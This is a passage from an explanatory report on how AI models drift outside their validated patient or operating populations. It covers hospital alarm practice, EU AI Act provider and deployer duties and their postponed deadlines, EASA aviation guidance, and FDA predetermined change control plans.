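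A hospital that cannot afford 70 reviews a week can decide to accept more risk and review only the patients furthest from the validation population. This can be reasonable, but the hospital should record it as a budget decision, not as a finding that the model is reliable further from that population.

Fewer, better alarms also help. One message that a ward's share has risen from 5 to 25 per cent is more useful to a manager than dozens of separate warnings, and it points to a cause to investigate. Each alarm should have a named person who must respond by a set date, and a default action, such as restricting use, if nobody responds.

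### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also assigns some of these tasks. Under the Act, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name is the provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, this statement should be clear and unambiguous, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The statement is the closest thing in the Act to a written envelope, although it can be wider than the validated envelope.

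Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must have a plan for monitoring them after sale. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's operation, and inform the provider if they find a risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. As datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a deployer can also take on these duties by changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

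Envelope migration fits this scheme awkwardly because the model stays the same. Suppose a hospital gradually starts using a high-risk model for children, although the provider intended it for adults. On a plain reading, the hospital is breaching the instructions for use but has not modified the system. It is uncertain how regulators will treat such cases. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

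Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
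| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties for such systems start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities. A company could therefore keep selling an unaltered model, and remain exempt, even as its customers became less and less like the population on which the model was originally tested.

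### Aviation in Europe

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. The 2026 regulation instead requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The regulation sets no deadline for those rules.

EASA's guidance on test coverage, which is still under development, gives more specific advice on operational design domains. Under this guidance, the developer has the main task, before the system enters service. If an airline later flies outside the domain, like the cargo operators in the take-off example, the developer's evidence does not cover those flights. The airline and the developer should agree beforehand who will record such flights and who must act on them.

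### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as devices. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. To avoid applying again for every update, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application.

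The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; new final edition August 2025) describes a plan with three parts: a list of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make; the methods for developing and testing each change, including the results it must achieve; and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, selling the device is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop the sales.

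This arrangement suits extending an envelope in steps, because the manufacturer has to set the acceptance criteria before seeing the results. The FDA also recommends test data that represent the device's intended patients, generally from several sites that did not supply training data.

According to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025), however, the changes in a plan must generally stay within the device's intended use and keep its indications for use, which describe the patients and conditions the device is for, though the FDA allows some exceptions. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) gives an example from the FDA's parallel draft for devices without AI, under which a plan for the highest-risk devices may specify a subgroup of a patient population that the indications already include. In August 2026, regulators from several countries took a similar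 position in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which assumes that the original intended use will stay the same, as Medmarc notes.

These plans cover changes that manufacturers make to a device, not changes in how hospitals use it. US law generally lets doctors use a legally sold device on patients outside its stated indications, so its use can migrate even when the manufacturer has no change to report.

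The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. In October 2026, the agency made finishing it a priority for the next twelve months (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). In August, the FDA (2026) had also asked for public comments on monitoring generative AI devices in use. Manufacturers must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a model that slowly becomes less accurate may harm patients without anyone tracing the harm to the device.
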